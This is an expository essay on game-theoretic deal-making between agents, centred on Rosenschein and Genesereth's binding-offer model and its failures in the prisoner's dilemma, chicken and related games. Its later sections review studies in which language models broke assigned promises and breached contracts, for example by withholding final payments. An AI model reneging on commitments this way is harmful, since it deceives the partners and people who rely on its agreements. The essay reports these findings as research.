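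The agents still risk offering too much. If both accept any payoff of at least 6, the arbiter chooses between a|a and b|b, and the expected payoff is 6.5. If both accept every joint move, it is 5.5. Under unique deal rationality, the agents can use Theorem 2 to leave out a|b, which has the lowest payoff in the matrix. Under individual deal rationality, they can use Theorem 5 to leave out everything except a|a, because every other joint move is worse for both. This use of Theorem 5 is sound because each agent knows that a rational partner will include a|a in any offer it makes, so neither needs a joint move with a lower payoff to get a deal.

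The game with two equally good plans had defeated the earlier work altogether:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | −1 | 2 |
| **Row plays b** | 2 | −1 |

Without communication, two agents following the same procedure could each expect at most 0.5 here. With offers, a|b and b|a are both best joint moves, and by Theorem 2 the agents can leave out a|a and b|b. Both then submit {a|b, b|a}. The arbiter picks one of these joint moves and tells the agents which, and each gets 2.

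Monotonic satisfaction is essential to this solution. If agents could choose freely between joint moves that give them the same payoff, one might offer only a|b and the other only b|a, and they would fail to agree. The condition requires an agent that offers one of these joint moves to offer the other too.

If the agents have different favourites, Theorem 1 does not guarantee any overlap. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent also has to reason about what the other will refuse. For some other games, Rosenschein and Genesereth also assume that both agents bargain in a similar way.

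### A missed gain that would have cost nothing

Rosenschein and Genesereth don't apply their theorems to the first matrix, but the calculation is short. Without a deal, the agents reach a|b and get 2/2. Only a|a gives the row agent more than 2, so by Theorem 2 it can offer only {a|a}. Only b|a gives the column agent more than 2, so it can offer only {b|a}. These offers don't overlap, so the agents miss b|a, which would have given the column agent 5 and the row agent the same 2 it gets without a deal.

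Neither agent has made an irrational offer, since neither could have done better against the other's offer. Theorem 5 doesn't exclude a|b either, because it excludes a joint move only if another is better for every agent, and b|a is no better than a|b for the row agent.

The theorems establish only that some rational offer group has a certain property. The row agent has a rational group that omits b|a, but {a|a, a|b, b|a} is also rational for it and would produce the deal. Theorem 5 likewise shows that each agent has a rational group without a certain joint move, but it doesn't guarantee that the groups the agents choose will overlap.

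The technical report also contains a matrix in which both agents would gain from the deal. It is the same as the first matrix except that the payoffs are 4/1 for a|a and 3/5 for b|a. Move a still strictly dominates b for the row agent. Rosenschein and Genesereth infer from this, in their Corollary 4, that the row agent can leave out every joint move in which it plays b, and so offer only a|a.

The paper cites Theorem 2 for this corollary, but the theorem doesn't support it. If the column agent's backup move is b, the row agent's no-deal payoff is 2, while b|a gives it 3. If the column agent offers {b|a} and the row agent follows the corollary, they get 2/2 instead of 3/5. A strictly dominated move can be an agent's part in a good deal, even though it is never a good backup move.

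Keeping every joint move that gives more than no deal would avoid this second failure. To get the no-loss gain in the first matrix, the row agent must also keep ties, by setting its minimum at its no-deal payoff instead of just above it. Keeping ties does the row agent no harm as long as the column agent is rational, since a rational column agent won't offer a|a for a payoff of 1. But if the column agent might carelessly accept everything, the row agent has a reason to offer only a|a, which would then give it 3, compared with an average of 2.33 from the wider offer. Both offers give the row agent 2 against the column agent's other two possible minimums, so {a|a} is never worse for the row agent and sometimes better.

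Later work treated ties differently. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) considers two postmen who can exchange letters to shorten their walks. A deal's value to each postman is the walking it saves him compared with delivering only his own letters. The agents may propose a deal only if it is Pareto optimal and leaves neither worse off than working alone. A deal can therefore qualify even if one postman saves nothing, as when he takes his colleague's letter to a mailbox he already walks past.

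If the agents in the first matrix applied the same two tests, only b|a would remain. The joint moves a|a and b|b are worse than no deal for at least one agent, and b|a is a Pareto improvement on a|b. Both agents would have to propose b|a. But each agent has to know the other's payoffs as well as its own to apply these tests.

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead break ties by assuming that a player who expects the same payoff either way will prefer a program that can renegotiate, because it allows more opportunities to coordinate. The row agent in the first matrix faces such a tie, since moving from a|b to b|a leaves its payoff at 2. If the programs can name only the four joint moves, b|a is the only Pareto improvement on a|b, and two programs that are willing to leave a|b will both name it.

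This is less certain if the programs can also name lotteries. A coin toss between a|a and b|a has expected payoffs of 2.5/3, which the row agent prefers to b|a. If one program names the coin toss and the other names b|a, they don't match, and both fall back on a|b. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, players will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough that each gets its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. Here that is 2 for the row agent and 1 for the column agent. Both agents already get at least that much from a|b, so this guarantee doesn't recover the missed gain.

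## The prisoner's dilemma with binding offers

In the first matrix, the agents missed a gain that would have cost neither of them anything. The prisoner's dilemma looks harder, because each agent's favourite joint move gives the other agent its worst payoff. Rosenschein and Genesereth nevertheless claim that rational agents who can make binding offers will cooperate in it. Here is the matrix again:

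| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays c** | 3/3 | 0/5 |
| **Row plays d** | 5/0 | 1/1 |

The row agent likes d|c best (5), then c|c (3), d|d (1) and c|d (0). The column agent likes c|d best, then c|c, d|d and d|c.

### The proof of Corollary 6

According to Corollary 6 in the technical report, agents will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they all know that they are all operating under individual deal rationality. This is the assumption that the others' offers are rational and fixed in advance. The proof starts from the row agent's side:

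1. The row agent can safely offer d|c, because this is its best joint move (Theorem 1).
2. It will not offer c|d. That joint move pays it 0, and playing d without a deal pays it at least 1 (Theorem 2).
3. It can leave out d|d, because both agents prefer c|c (Theorem 5).
4. The column agent will not offer d|c, which pays that agent 0 (Theorem 2 again, from the other side).
5. The row agent now knows that nobody will match its favourite. If it adds c|c to its offer, it gets 3 when the column agent also offers c|c, and otherwise it gets what it would have got anyway. So {d|c, c|c} is a rational offer.
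6. The column agent reasons the same way and offers {c|d, c|c}.

The two offers have only c|c in common, so c|c is the deal and each agent gets 3. Both agents still have d as their backup move. The corollary doesn't make c a rational choice on its own, and the agents play c only because the deal compels them to.

Step 3 relies on Theorem 5, which is false in general because an agent may need a lower-paying joint move to get a deal. The row agent loses nothing by relying on the theorem here, because the only joint move that pays it less than d|d is c|d, which is worse for it than no deal. The row agent could also have used Theorem 2 instead, since d|d pays it 1, which is no more than the lowest payoff it might get without a deal.

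Step 5 depends on an assumption missing from the corollary. If the column agent's backup move were c, the row agent could play d without a deal and get 5, so it wouldn't want c|c. Step 5 therefore requires the row agent to know that the column agent will play d if there is no deal. This assumption is about moves, not offers, and is easy to establish because d strictly dominates c for the column agent.

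An agent that defects without communicating needs to know only its own payoffs. To follow this proof, the row agent must also know the column agent's payoffs and know that the column agent is rational. Otherwise it couldn't tell that the column agent will refuse d|c and play d as its backup move. Discussing Theorem 5, Rosenschein and Genesereth remark that agents don't need higher levels of knowledge, such as knowing that the others know that everyone is rational. The same seems true of steps 1 to 5.

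Steps 2, 4 and 6 are less secure, because they treat a rational offer as the offer the agent will make. Step 5, for example, shows only that {d|c, c|c} is one rational offer for the row agent.

### Choosing an offer group as a game

One way to test these steps is to treat the choice of offer group as a game of its own, with d as the backup move for both agents. Monotonic satisfaction leaves each agent four groups, apart from offering nothing:

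- **H** contains only the agent's own best joint move. For the row agent this is {d|c}, and for the column agent it is {c|d}.
- **C** adds c|c.
- **L** adds d|d as well.
- **A** contains all four joint moves.

The table gives the expected payoffs when a fair arbiter picks from the agreement set. Every entry follows from the rules of the procedure and the payoffs above, though the table doesn't come from the technical report.

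| | Column offers H | Column offers C | Column offers L | Column offers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row offers H** | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 5/0 |
| **Row offers C** | 1/1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 4/1.5 |
| **Row offers L** | 1/1 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 3/1.33 |
| **Row offers A** | 0/5 | 1.5/4 | 1.33/3 | 2.25/2.25 |

For example, if the row agent offers C and the column agent offers A, the agreement set is {d|c, c|c}. The row agent expects a payoff of 4, the average of 5 and 3, and the column agent expects 1.5, the average of 0 and 3. If both offer L, the arbiter chooses between c|c and d|d, and each agent expects 2.

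C strictly dominates A. Whatever the column agent offers, the row agent gets more from C (1, 3, 3 or 4) than from A (0, 1.5, 1.33 or 2.25). This fixes steps 2 and 4, because neither agent has a reason to offer the joint move that gives it 0. If agents may also offer nothing, C only weakly dominates A, since both lead to 1 when the other agent offers nothing.

Once both agents have ruled out A, C weakly dominates the other two groups, H and L. Offering H always gives a payoff of 1. Offering L gives 1 against H, 3 against C and 2 against L, while offering C gives 1 against H and 3 against either C or L. If the agents also rule out H and L, they both offer C and cooperate.

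An agent can rule out H only after it has concluded that the other agent will not choose A, accepting everything, because H yields 5 against A while C yields 4. Step 4 uses this knowledge of the other agent's rationality. The agent can rule out L even while A is still possible, since C is never worse than L and sometimes better.

### Why two rational agents can still miss the deal

In the first column of the table, the column agent offers only its favourite outcome, and the row agent gets 1 whether it chooses H, C or L. The row agent gains nothing by also offering c|c, because the column agent hasn't offered it. The same is true for the column agent if the row agent chooses H. H against H is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it ends without a deal at d|d, although both agents would prefer c|c.

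Each agent correctly expects the other to offer only its own favourite, and replies as well as it can. It doesn't help if each knows that the other is rational, that the other knows this, and so on for any number of levels. A rational agent can offer H if it expects H, and it can expect H from another rational agent that also expects H.

Corollary 6 therefore requires both agents to be rational and to add c|c even when they might gain nothing by it. An agent that avoids weakly dominated offers will add it, and so will one that adds every harmless joint move that might lead to a better deal. Two agents that knew they would submit the same kind of group would also choose C, because they would only have to compare the diagonal payoffs in the table (1, 3, 2 and 2.25).

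The best defence of the corollary is that offering c|c never leaves an agent worse off once A is ruled out. If the row agent thinks there is even a 1% chance that the column agent will offer c|c, and is sure that it won't offer everything, C is strictly better than H. The failure at H against H persists only if both agents are completely certain that the other will hold out. That is a strong assumption, since the other agent gains nothing by holding out.

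This reply doesn't require the agent to rule out A entirely, which might seem arbitrary when it is open to c|c. Suppose the other agent offers A with probability *r*, C or L with probability *q*, and H otherwise. Compared with H, offering C gains the agent 2 with probability *q* and loses it 1 with probability *r*, so C is better whenever *r* is less than 2*q*. One reason to think A is less likely than C is that, against an agent that offers H, carelessly offering everything loses 1, while carelessly adding c|c loses nothing.

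Language-model agents sometimes accept deals that are worse for them than no deal. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate contracts between a catering supplier and a customer. About 15% of the contracts the models agreed on left at least one side no better off than having no contract. Even if an agent in the prisoner's dilemma accepted everything 15% of the time, H would be the better offer only if the agent offered C or L less than 7.5% of the time. The comparison is loose, because most of the bad contracts came from settings with unpredictable prices and deliveries, where a contract's value was hard to work out. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can read its payoff for each deal from the matrix.

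### More rounds do not remove the problem

The agents may fail to agree on c|c even if they can exchange offers repeatedly. *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025) shows this with a model in which each player announces the move it would agree to make. If all players repeat their announcements in the next round, those moves become binding. Otherwise the negotiation continues, with no limit on the number of rounds, and delay does not reduce the players' payoffs. The players know all the payoffs, and they may announce only moves that they could end up agreeing to.

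Gavan works out exactly which outcomes two players can agree on. Each player needs a punishment outcome in which it is making its best reply and its payoff is no higher than in the other player's punishment outcome. The players can then agree on any outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff from its own punishment outcome.

Gavan's general result leaves one step to the reader when applied to the prisoner's dilemma. The best reply is always d, so the row agent's punishment would have to be d|d or d|c. But d|c gives the row agent 5, more than it could get from any punishment of the column agent. This leaves d|d, and the same argument gives d|d for the column agent. The agents can therefore agree only on c|c, which gives 3/3, or d|d, which gives 1/1. The offer game has the same two results in equilibrium when each agent chooses one group for certain.

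The explanation is also much the same. A player who believes that the other will never confirm c|c gains nothing by proposing it. The other player might take the proposal as an invitation, but in Gavan's words players are "free to infer nothing from the signals of others". The one difference is that the players in Gavan's model bind themselves to d|d, while those in the offer game reach it because they have no deal.

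Gavan also considers players who can change their negotiating strategies together. Two agents that both offer H could then switch to C together, and both would gain. This would rule out the bad equilibrium, but it assumes that the agents can already agree on how to negotiate. It also fails in some games, where no equilibrium survives such joint changes.

### What happens when nobody enforces the deal

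Suppose both agents have offered c|c and the arbiter has announced it, but nobody enforces the agreement. Each agent then faces the original dilemma, where d gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both break the agreement and the outcome is d|d.

The same holds for every other deal. If the arbiter announces d|c, for example, the column agent will play d instead of c and get 1 instead of 0. Without enforcement, every entry in the offer table therefore becomes 1/1, and the agents' offers no longer matter. Game theorists call such offers cheap talk, meaning messages that are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs.

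Rosenschein and Genesereth wrote in the technical report that the dilemma disappears "with the presence of communication", but changed "communication" to "binding promises" in the conference version. The later wording is the accurate one, because communication alone would not stop their agents from defecting.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a close test of this prediction with language models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. They told each of nine models, most released in 2025, what it and the other players had publicly promised to do in a game. Each model then chose its real action once, in private. Across six games with three to five players, the models broke 56.6% of the promises.

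This average is a poor guide to the prisoner's dilemma because it includes games in which a broken promise hurts nobody. The Diner's Dilemma is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Several diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. With three diners, each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who alone orders the expensive dish gets 6. The expensive dish strictly dominates the cheap one, as d does in the prisoner's dilemma.

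In half of the Diner's Dilemma scenarios, the experimenters assigned the models a promise to order the cheap dish. Five of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-235B) broke this promise every time, counting the most common of five answers as the model's choice. The three GPT-5 models also kept every promise to order the expensive dish, so they made the dominant move in every scenario, whichever promise they were assigned.

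Other models behaved differently, so the argument for d|d fits some models very well and others badly. With three diners, DeepSeek-v3.2 always ordered the cheap dish, even when it had promised to order the expensive one. In the Public Goods game, where each player does best by contributing nothing, Qwen3-30B kept all its promises.

The test may also exaggerate how easily models break promises, because the models hadn't chosen them and were told to maximise their own payout. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they had made themselves, but didn't test this.

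Promises work better when the players meet again. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an AI or with each other and could exchange messages. They kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate, but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of language models played ten rounds with the same four payoffs as in the matrix above, and exchanged non-binding messages before each move. In both designs, an agent that breaks a promise risks losing the other's cooperation in later rounds. The argument for d|d above doesn't cover this case because it applies to a single encounter.

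### Failing to agree and failing to comply

The agents can thus end at d|d either because they never agree on c|c or because they agree on it and don't keep the agreement. An observer couldn't tell which had happened from the final moves alone, but the remedies are different. Even perfect enforcement doesn't help two agents that both offer H, because they have no deal to enforce, while agents that would break any deal they made wouldn't benefit from better offers.

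An agent without a deal plays d and gets at least 1, but an agent that keeps an agreement while the other breaks it gets 0. An agent that expects the other to break the agreement may therefore refuse to cooperate, even after both have said they would.

Sajja and colleagues measured failure to agree and failure to comply separately. Of 162 negotiating pairs, 159 reached an agreement. But the pairs had up to 50 rounds, so this is weak evidence of how often they would have agreed in a single exchange of offers. To measure compliance, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a partner that kept its side for as long as the model did. No outside party enforced the contracts.

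The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of the games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment once it had received all the goods. At that point the supplier had nothing left to withhold, so the customer faced the same choice as an agent in a single prisoner's dilemma whose partner has already cooperated. Sajja and colleagues point out that, without repeated dealings, reputation or outside enforcement, complying may not be in an agent's interest even when both sides would gain by committing to it.

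## Holding out for more: chicken, battle of the sexes and similar games

An agent gains nothing by holding out for its favourite joint move in the prisoner's dilemma, because a rational partner would rather have no deal. Holding out can help in games where the agents rank several acceptable deals differently, because the partner may prefer a poor deal to none. The theorems about rational offers don't determine what an agent should do in such games, so Rosenschein and Genesereth add an assumption about how the other agent bargains and make some changes to the offers that agents can make.

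### Agents that use the same minimum

They introduce the assumption with this matrix, where the agents at least agree that 3/3 is better than 2/2:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 3/3 | 2/2 |
| **Row plays b** | 5/0 | 0/5 |

The row agent can safely offer b|a, which pays it 5, and can leave out b|b, which pays it 0. But should it also accept 3, or even 2? That depends on its partner, since some agents may be tougher deal-makers than others. Rosenschein and Genesereth call two agents similar bargainers if they use the same minimum payoff. The row agent then has three possibilities to compare:

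- With a minimum of 5, the row agent offers {b|a} and the column agent offers {b|b}, so there is no deal.
- With a minimum of 3, both agents add a|a to their favourites. The deal is a|a, and each gets 3.
- With a minimum of 2, both also add a|b. The arbiter chooses between a|a and a|b, and each gets 3 or 2.

The set {3} dominates {2, 3}, so both agents should choose a minimum of 3. This requires common knowledge that they are similar bargainers, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

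The comparison ignores what the agents would get without a deal, which Rosenschein and Genesereth regard as underdetermined. No pair of moves is stable here. If both agents play a, the row agent wants to switch to b, then the column agent wants to switch to b, then the row agent wants to switch back to a, and then the column agent does too. In the only equilibrium, the agents choose at random. The row agent plays a with probability 5/6, the column agent plays a with probability 1/2, and each expects a payoff of 2.5.

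If the agents expect 2.5 without a deal, each would refuse 2 but accept 3, and they hardly need to be similar bargainers. Adding a|a to one's favourite can then only help against any partner that refuses a payoff of 0, as adding mutual cooperation did in the prisoner's dilemma. The assumption still excludes the case in which both agents hold out because each is certain that the other will.

### Whether one agent's 3 equals another's

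A shared minimum makes sense only if the agents measure their payoffs on the same scale. Rosenschein and Genesereth admit that utility theory does not ordinarily allow utilities to be compared between agents. An agent's utilities represent its own preferences, including those between gambles. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves those preferences unchanged.

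It can change the deal, though. If we add 10 to each of the column agent's payoffs in the matrix above, they become 13, 12, 10 and 15. With a shared minimum of 5, the column agent now accepts all four joint moves, while the row agent still offers only b|a. So the deal is b|a, the column agent's worst outcome, although neither agent's preferences have changed.

Measuring each agent's payoffs from its no-deal level removes the effect of adding a constant to them, but not the effect of using different units. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution avoids both problems by choosing the outcome with the largest product of the two agents' gains over no deal. Doubling one agent's payoffs doubles every product, so the chosen outcome stays the same.

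Nash's solution depends on attitudes to risk. Zhang and Zhang (2014), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, give an example in which two players divide a cake and get nothing if they disagree. Player A's utility is its percentage share, and player B's is the square of its share. Nash's solution gives A 33.3% and B 66.7%. If B's utility is simply its share, B still ranks the shares in the same order, but the solution becomes an equal split. Squaring the share represents a player that would rather gamble on getting the whole cake than take half for certain, and Nash's solution gives such a player a larger share.

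### Chicken and random choice

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve (a) or drive straight (b).

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 3/3 | 2/5 |
| **Row plays b** | 5/2 | collision, the worst outcome for both |

Two similar bargainers with a minimum of 3 agree on a|a and get 3 each. With a minimum of 2, their agreement set is {a|a, a|b, b|a}, and each might get 2, 3 or 5. Neither {3} nor {2, 3, 5} dominates the other, so the basic model doesn't determine which minimum the agents should choose.

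Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore let agents take the arbiter's probabilities into account. A fair draw from the three joint moves is worth 3.33 to each driver, the average of 2, 3 and 5. This is better than a certain 3 because each unequal outcome gives the drivers a total of 7, while a|a gives them 6. A coin toss between only the unequal outcomes would be worth 3.5, but under monotonic satisfaction an agent cannot accept 2 and 5 while refusing 3.

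The wider offer also makes an agent easy to exploit. If the row agent expects the column agent to accept anything worth at least 2, it can offer b|a alone and guarantee itself 5. If both agents reason this way, they reach no deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, but the incentives behind the two failures differ.

### When holding out pays

The difference appears when we treat the choice of a minimum as a separate game. To keep the calculation simple, suppose each driver gets 1 if there is no deal. The expected payoffs below follow from the rules of the procedure and do not come from the technical report.

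| | Column's minimum is 5 | Column's minimum is 3 | Column's minimum is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row's minimum is 5** | 1/1 | 1/1 | 5/2 |
| **Row's minimum is 3** | 1/1 | 3/3 | 4/2.5 |
| **Row's minimum is 2** | 2/5 | 2.5/4 | 3.33/3.33 |

If neither driver randomises, this game has three equilibria. In one, both drivers choose a minimum of 3 and agree on a|a. In the other two, one driver holds out for 5 and the other accepts 2. The cell where each gets 3.33 is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise its minimum to 5 and get 5.

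In the prisoner's dilemma, holding out was never the better choice once the agents had ruled out accepting everything. In chicken, holding out is the best reply to a partner that yields, and yielding is the best reply to a partner that holds out, because it gives a payoff of 2 rather than 1. A reputation for stubbornness would therefore help an agent in chicken, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would only lose the agent deals.

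If nothing settles who should yield, the drivers may randomise. In one equilibrium, each driver sets its minimum at 5 with probability 5/8 and at 2 with probability 3/8. A minimum of 5 then brings 1 with probability 5/8 and 5 with probability 3/8, an average of 2.5. A minimum of 2 also averages 2.5, and a minimum of 3 averages only 2.125, so neither driver can gain by changing its strategy. Both hold out with probability 25/64, so talks fail 39% of the time. In another equilibrium, the drivers randomise over all three minimums, talks fail 30% of the time and each driver expects about 2.66. In both equilibria, each driver expects less than the 3 it would have got if both had agreed to swerve.

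Miller (2005), in *Bargaining Tactics*, describes bargaining as a game of chicken in which each side can stand firm or give in. The outcomes, from best to worst, are winning, compromise, losing and punishment. The minimums of 5 and 2 produce the same structure, with payoffs of 5, 3.33, 2 and 1. Miller adds that a bargainer may use tactics to make the other side give in, so that standing firm is safe. One tactic is to announce a minimum first and refuse to change it. The 1985 procedure prevents this by having everyone submit offers at the same time.

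The temptation to hold out depends on what the agents would get if talks failed. A no-deal payoff of 1 fits two drivers who would both drive straight without a deal and who value the collision at 1. But they might play chicken's mixed equilibrium, in which each swerves with some probability. If the collision is worth 0, each swerves half the time and expects 2.5. Making the collision worse doesn't reduce this payoff, because the drivers then swerve more often. Since a deal worth 2 is now worse than no deal, neither driver has a reason to accept it. The game is then like the prisoner's dilemma, and a minimum of 3 is the sensible choice. Agents are most exposed to hold-outs when failed talks would leave them with less than the worst deal on offer.

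### Both or nothing

Battle of the sexes has no moderate deal to fall back on. In the traditional story, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The two space-station robots can play the same game. They must still take different jobs, but suppose that both now prefer job b:

| | Column takes job a | Column takes job b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row takes job a** | 0/0 | 1/2 |
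| **Row takes job b** | 2/1 | 0/0 |

If each robot offers both a|b and b|a, the arbiter tosses a coin and each expects 1.5. A robot that expects the other to be this flexible can hold out for job b and get 2. If both hold out, they have to choose their jobs separately. In the mixed equilibrium without a deal, each takes job b with probability 2/3 and expects only 2/3. Yielding and taking job a pays 1, so a robot does better to yield if the other is certain to hold out. In the mixed equilibrium of the offer game, each robot holds out with probability 3/5, so talks fail 36% of the time and each robot expects 1.2.

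Rosenschein and Genesereth propose conjunctive offers as a remedy. A robot can offer "a|b and b|a" as one item, which the other must match exactly. If both robots make this offer, the arbiter tosses a coin between the two deals. Each robot then expects 1.5, the same as if both had made flexible offers in the ordinary way. But a robot that holds out for b|a alone now gets no deal, because its partner hasn't agreed to b|a on its own, and it expects 2/3 instead of 2. Two conjunctive offers are therefore an equilibrium, unlike two flexible ones.

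But the older equilibria remain. A robot that is sure its partner will demand job b still does best to accept job a. Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore claim a unique solution only for agents that are also similar bargainers, which excludes pairs where one holds out and the other yields.

Because offers must match exactly, the robots have no deal if one makes the conjunctive offer and the other offers a|b and b|a as separate items, even though both would accept a coin toss. A coin-toss deal needs little enforcement once the coin has landed, because the robot that loses gets 1 from job a and would get 0 if both robots took job b. The same is true of a coin toss between the two unequal outcomes in chicken. But if the drivers agree that both will swerve, each has a reason to break the agreement, because a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5.

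Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest going further by letting agents combine joint moves with "and", "or" and "not". Zhang and Zhang's bargaining model uses demands of roughly this kind. Each side states its demands as logical formulas and ranks them by how firmly it will defend them. In one example, a husband wants a new car and a holiday at home, while his wife wants a trip to Europe, a new kitchen and no bank loan. Both accept that they can take only one holiday and that paying for both the car and the trip would require a loan. These formulas show which demands conflict, and an agreement should then keep as many of each side's firmest demands as possible without contradiction. A payoff matrix would need an entry for every combination of car, kitchen, loan and holidays.

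### Bundling several games

Agents that will meet a known number of times can make a trade instead of tossing a coin. Rosenschein and Genesereth describe how to combine *n* games with known payoffs into one larger game. A move in the larger game combines one move from each original game, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the original games. For example, two rounds of the robots' game become one game with 4 × 4 = 16 joint moves.

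The larger game has a moderate deal that the original lacked. If the robots take turns at job b, each gets 2 + 1 = 3 for certain. If each robot sets a minimum of 3, it offers both ways of taking turns, plus the deal that gives it job b twice. Their agreement set then contains only the two ways of taking turns, and neither robot can gain by changing its minimum. But one robot could still demand job b both times, and the other would get 2 by giving in, compared with 4/3 from two rounds without a deal.

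Bundling helps more when the robots care about different rounds. Suppose the first round matters ten times as much as the second to the row robot, and the reverse is true for the column robot. A coin toss in each round is worth 16.5 to each robot (15 from the round that matters more to it and 1.5 from the other). If each robot instead takes job b in the round that matters more to it, both get 21.

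Adding the payoffs may be misleading. Rosenschein and Genesereth call it reasonable but note that utility theory doesn't justify it. A second evening at the opera may be worth less to someone who went the night before, in which case the payoff from both evenings isn't the sum of their separate payoffs.

The Bargaining Table, a game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), combines several small contests and doesn't let the players talk. Two players have positions on a 9 × 9 board with several disks on it. Each privately assigns every disk to itself or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, the assigned player gets its value, and otherwise both lose 20% of that value. If the players have no cue and play the mixed equilibrium for a single disk, each claims it with probability 6/7, they disagree about 76% of the time, and each loses slightly on average. The board can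 supply a cue, for example if each player takes the disks nearest to it.

The experiment paired the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of people who had played the game earlier. The model did about as well as a player with a cooperative strategy. Holding out could not have made these opponents yield, because their choices were already fixed. The result therefore indicates how well the model predicted people's divisions, but provides little evidence of how it would behave towards an opponent that was holding out.

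### Demanding a share of a pie

In Nash's demand game, published in 1953, each of two players names a single number, the share of a pie it demands, at the same time as the other. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get their no-deal payoffs.

A demand resembles the minimum that defines an offer group, but a player loses more by making a modest demand than by setting a modest minimum. In chicken, a driver with a minimum of 2 may still get 3 or 5 from the arbiter. A player that demands 30% of the pie gets exactly 30%, even if its opponent demands only 40% and the remaining 30% is wasted.

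If the players get nothing without a deal, every exact division of the pie is an equilibrium. If one player demands 70%, for example, the other does best by demanding 30%, and vice versa. Both players demanding the whole pie is also an equilibrium, since neither can get anything by asking for less. This corresponds to two agents that both hold out in the prisoner's dilemma. Nash narrowed down the equilibria by making the players slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible. As this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria approach the division that maximises the product of the players' gains, which is his bargaining solution. The uncertainty gives each player a reason not to push its demand up to the limit, but the argument requires both players to know how the uncertainty works.

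Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on 38 games, including the demand game and two versions of chicken. Only 16 of the models, mostly small ones, played each other, and their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the pie. Two players that each demanded 32% would leave more than a third of it unclaimed, so for many of these models asking for too little may be a bigger problem than holding out. We can't tell from the averages alone, because a model that demands 20% half the time and 70% the other half averages 45% but still often fails to agree. Games also usually lasted ten rounds, which let a model adjust to its opponent.

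Models' demands also had little relation to how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Models that cooperated about 70% of the time did not demand less than others. This fits the difference between the two offer games, because willingness to cooperate doesn't determine how to divide the gains. The evidence from chicken is weaker. Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on Affonso's index of risk-taking, which suggests that they seldom drove straight. But the index also covers a signalling game and a cheap-talk game, and the larger models had only one trial against each fixed strategy.

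At least one model is less modest under a deadline. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), pairs of language models bargained in at most six messages, and GPT-5.1 often asked for more in the final offer than it had before. Against other models, it did so in 53 of the 70 final offers it made with full information and in 19 of the 49 it made with coarser information. Against copies of itself, the figures were 13 of 17 and 2 of 5. The final offer is a good time to hold out because the other side can only accept it or get nothing, and better information makes it easier to judge how little the other side would accept. These figures cover only negotiations that lasted until a final offer, which may have been the difficult ones.

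### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents can also miss a deal when neither is greedy. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied agents whose owners had trained them separately on different standards of fairness. Their simplest example is an asymmetric battle of the sexes, where two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, each gets 0.

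Maximizing the total payoff, the utilitarian standard, selects Bach, with 5 against 4. An egalitarian standard maximizes the lower payoff and selects Stravinsky, where it is 2 instead of 1. The product of the payoffs is highest for a fair coin toss between the concerts, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. All three standards are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names would not change the result. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of 3/2 and 2/3, all impartial standards select the coin toss, so the problem doesn't arise.

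Suppose the row player is egalitarian and the column player is utilitarian. The row player insists on Stravinsky, although it would get 4 instead of 2 from Bach. The column player insists on Bach, although it would get 2 instead of 1 from Stravinsky. Each insists on the concert that is worse for itself, so both get 0. Monotonic satisfaction would prevent this if these payoffs were the players' full utilities, but they aren't if the players also care about fairness.

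Part of the disagreement may come from the units. Doubling the column player's payoffs changes the game to 4/2 and 2/4, and every impartial standard recommends the coin toss. The original numbers give no reason to prefer either concert if the payoffs are utilities without a common unit, but the two standards really conflict if the payoffs are amounts of money or hours of work.

Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents on repeated versions of such games. One of their algorithms learns to cooperate according to a chosen standard and to punish a partner that defects. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents typically cooperated when they met. In the games where ideas of fairness conflict, separately trained agents with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. In a game about collecting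 coins on a grid, some agents mistook their partner's use of a different standard for defection and punished it.

The remedy was to give each agent a set of acceptable standards. If an agent noticed its partner following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own set. Coordination then failed only when the two sets shared no standard. Even an agent that accepts only one standard can coordinate with a more flexible partner, as long as the partner's set includes that standard. Stastny and colleagues liken these sets to the offer groups of 1985, with standards in place of joint moves. However, all the agents knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers had chosen the standards for them in advance.

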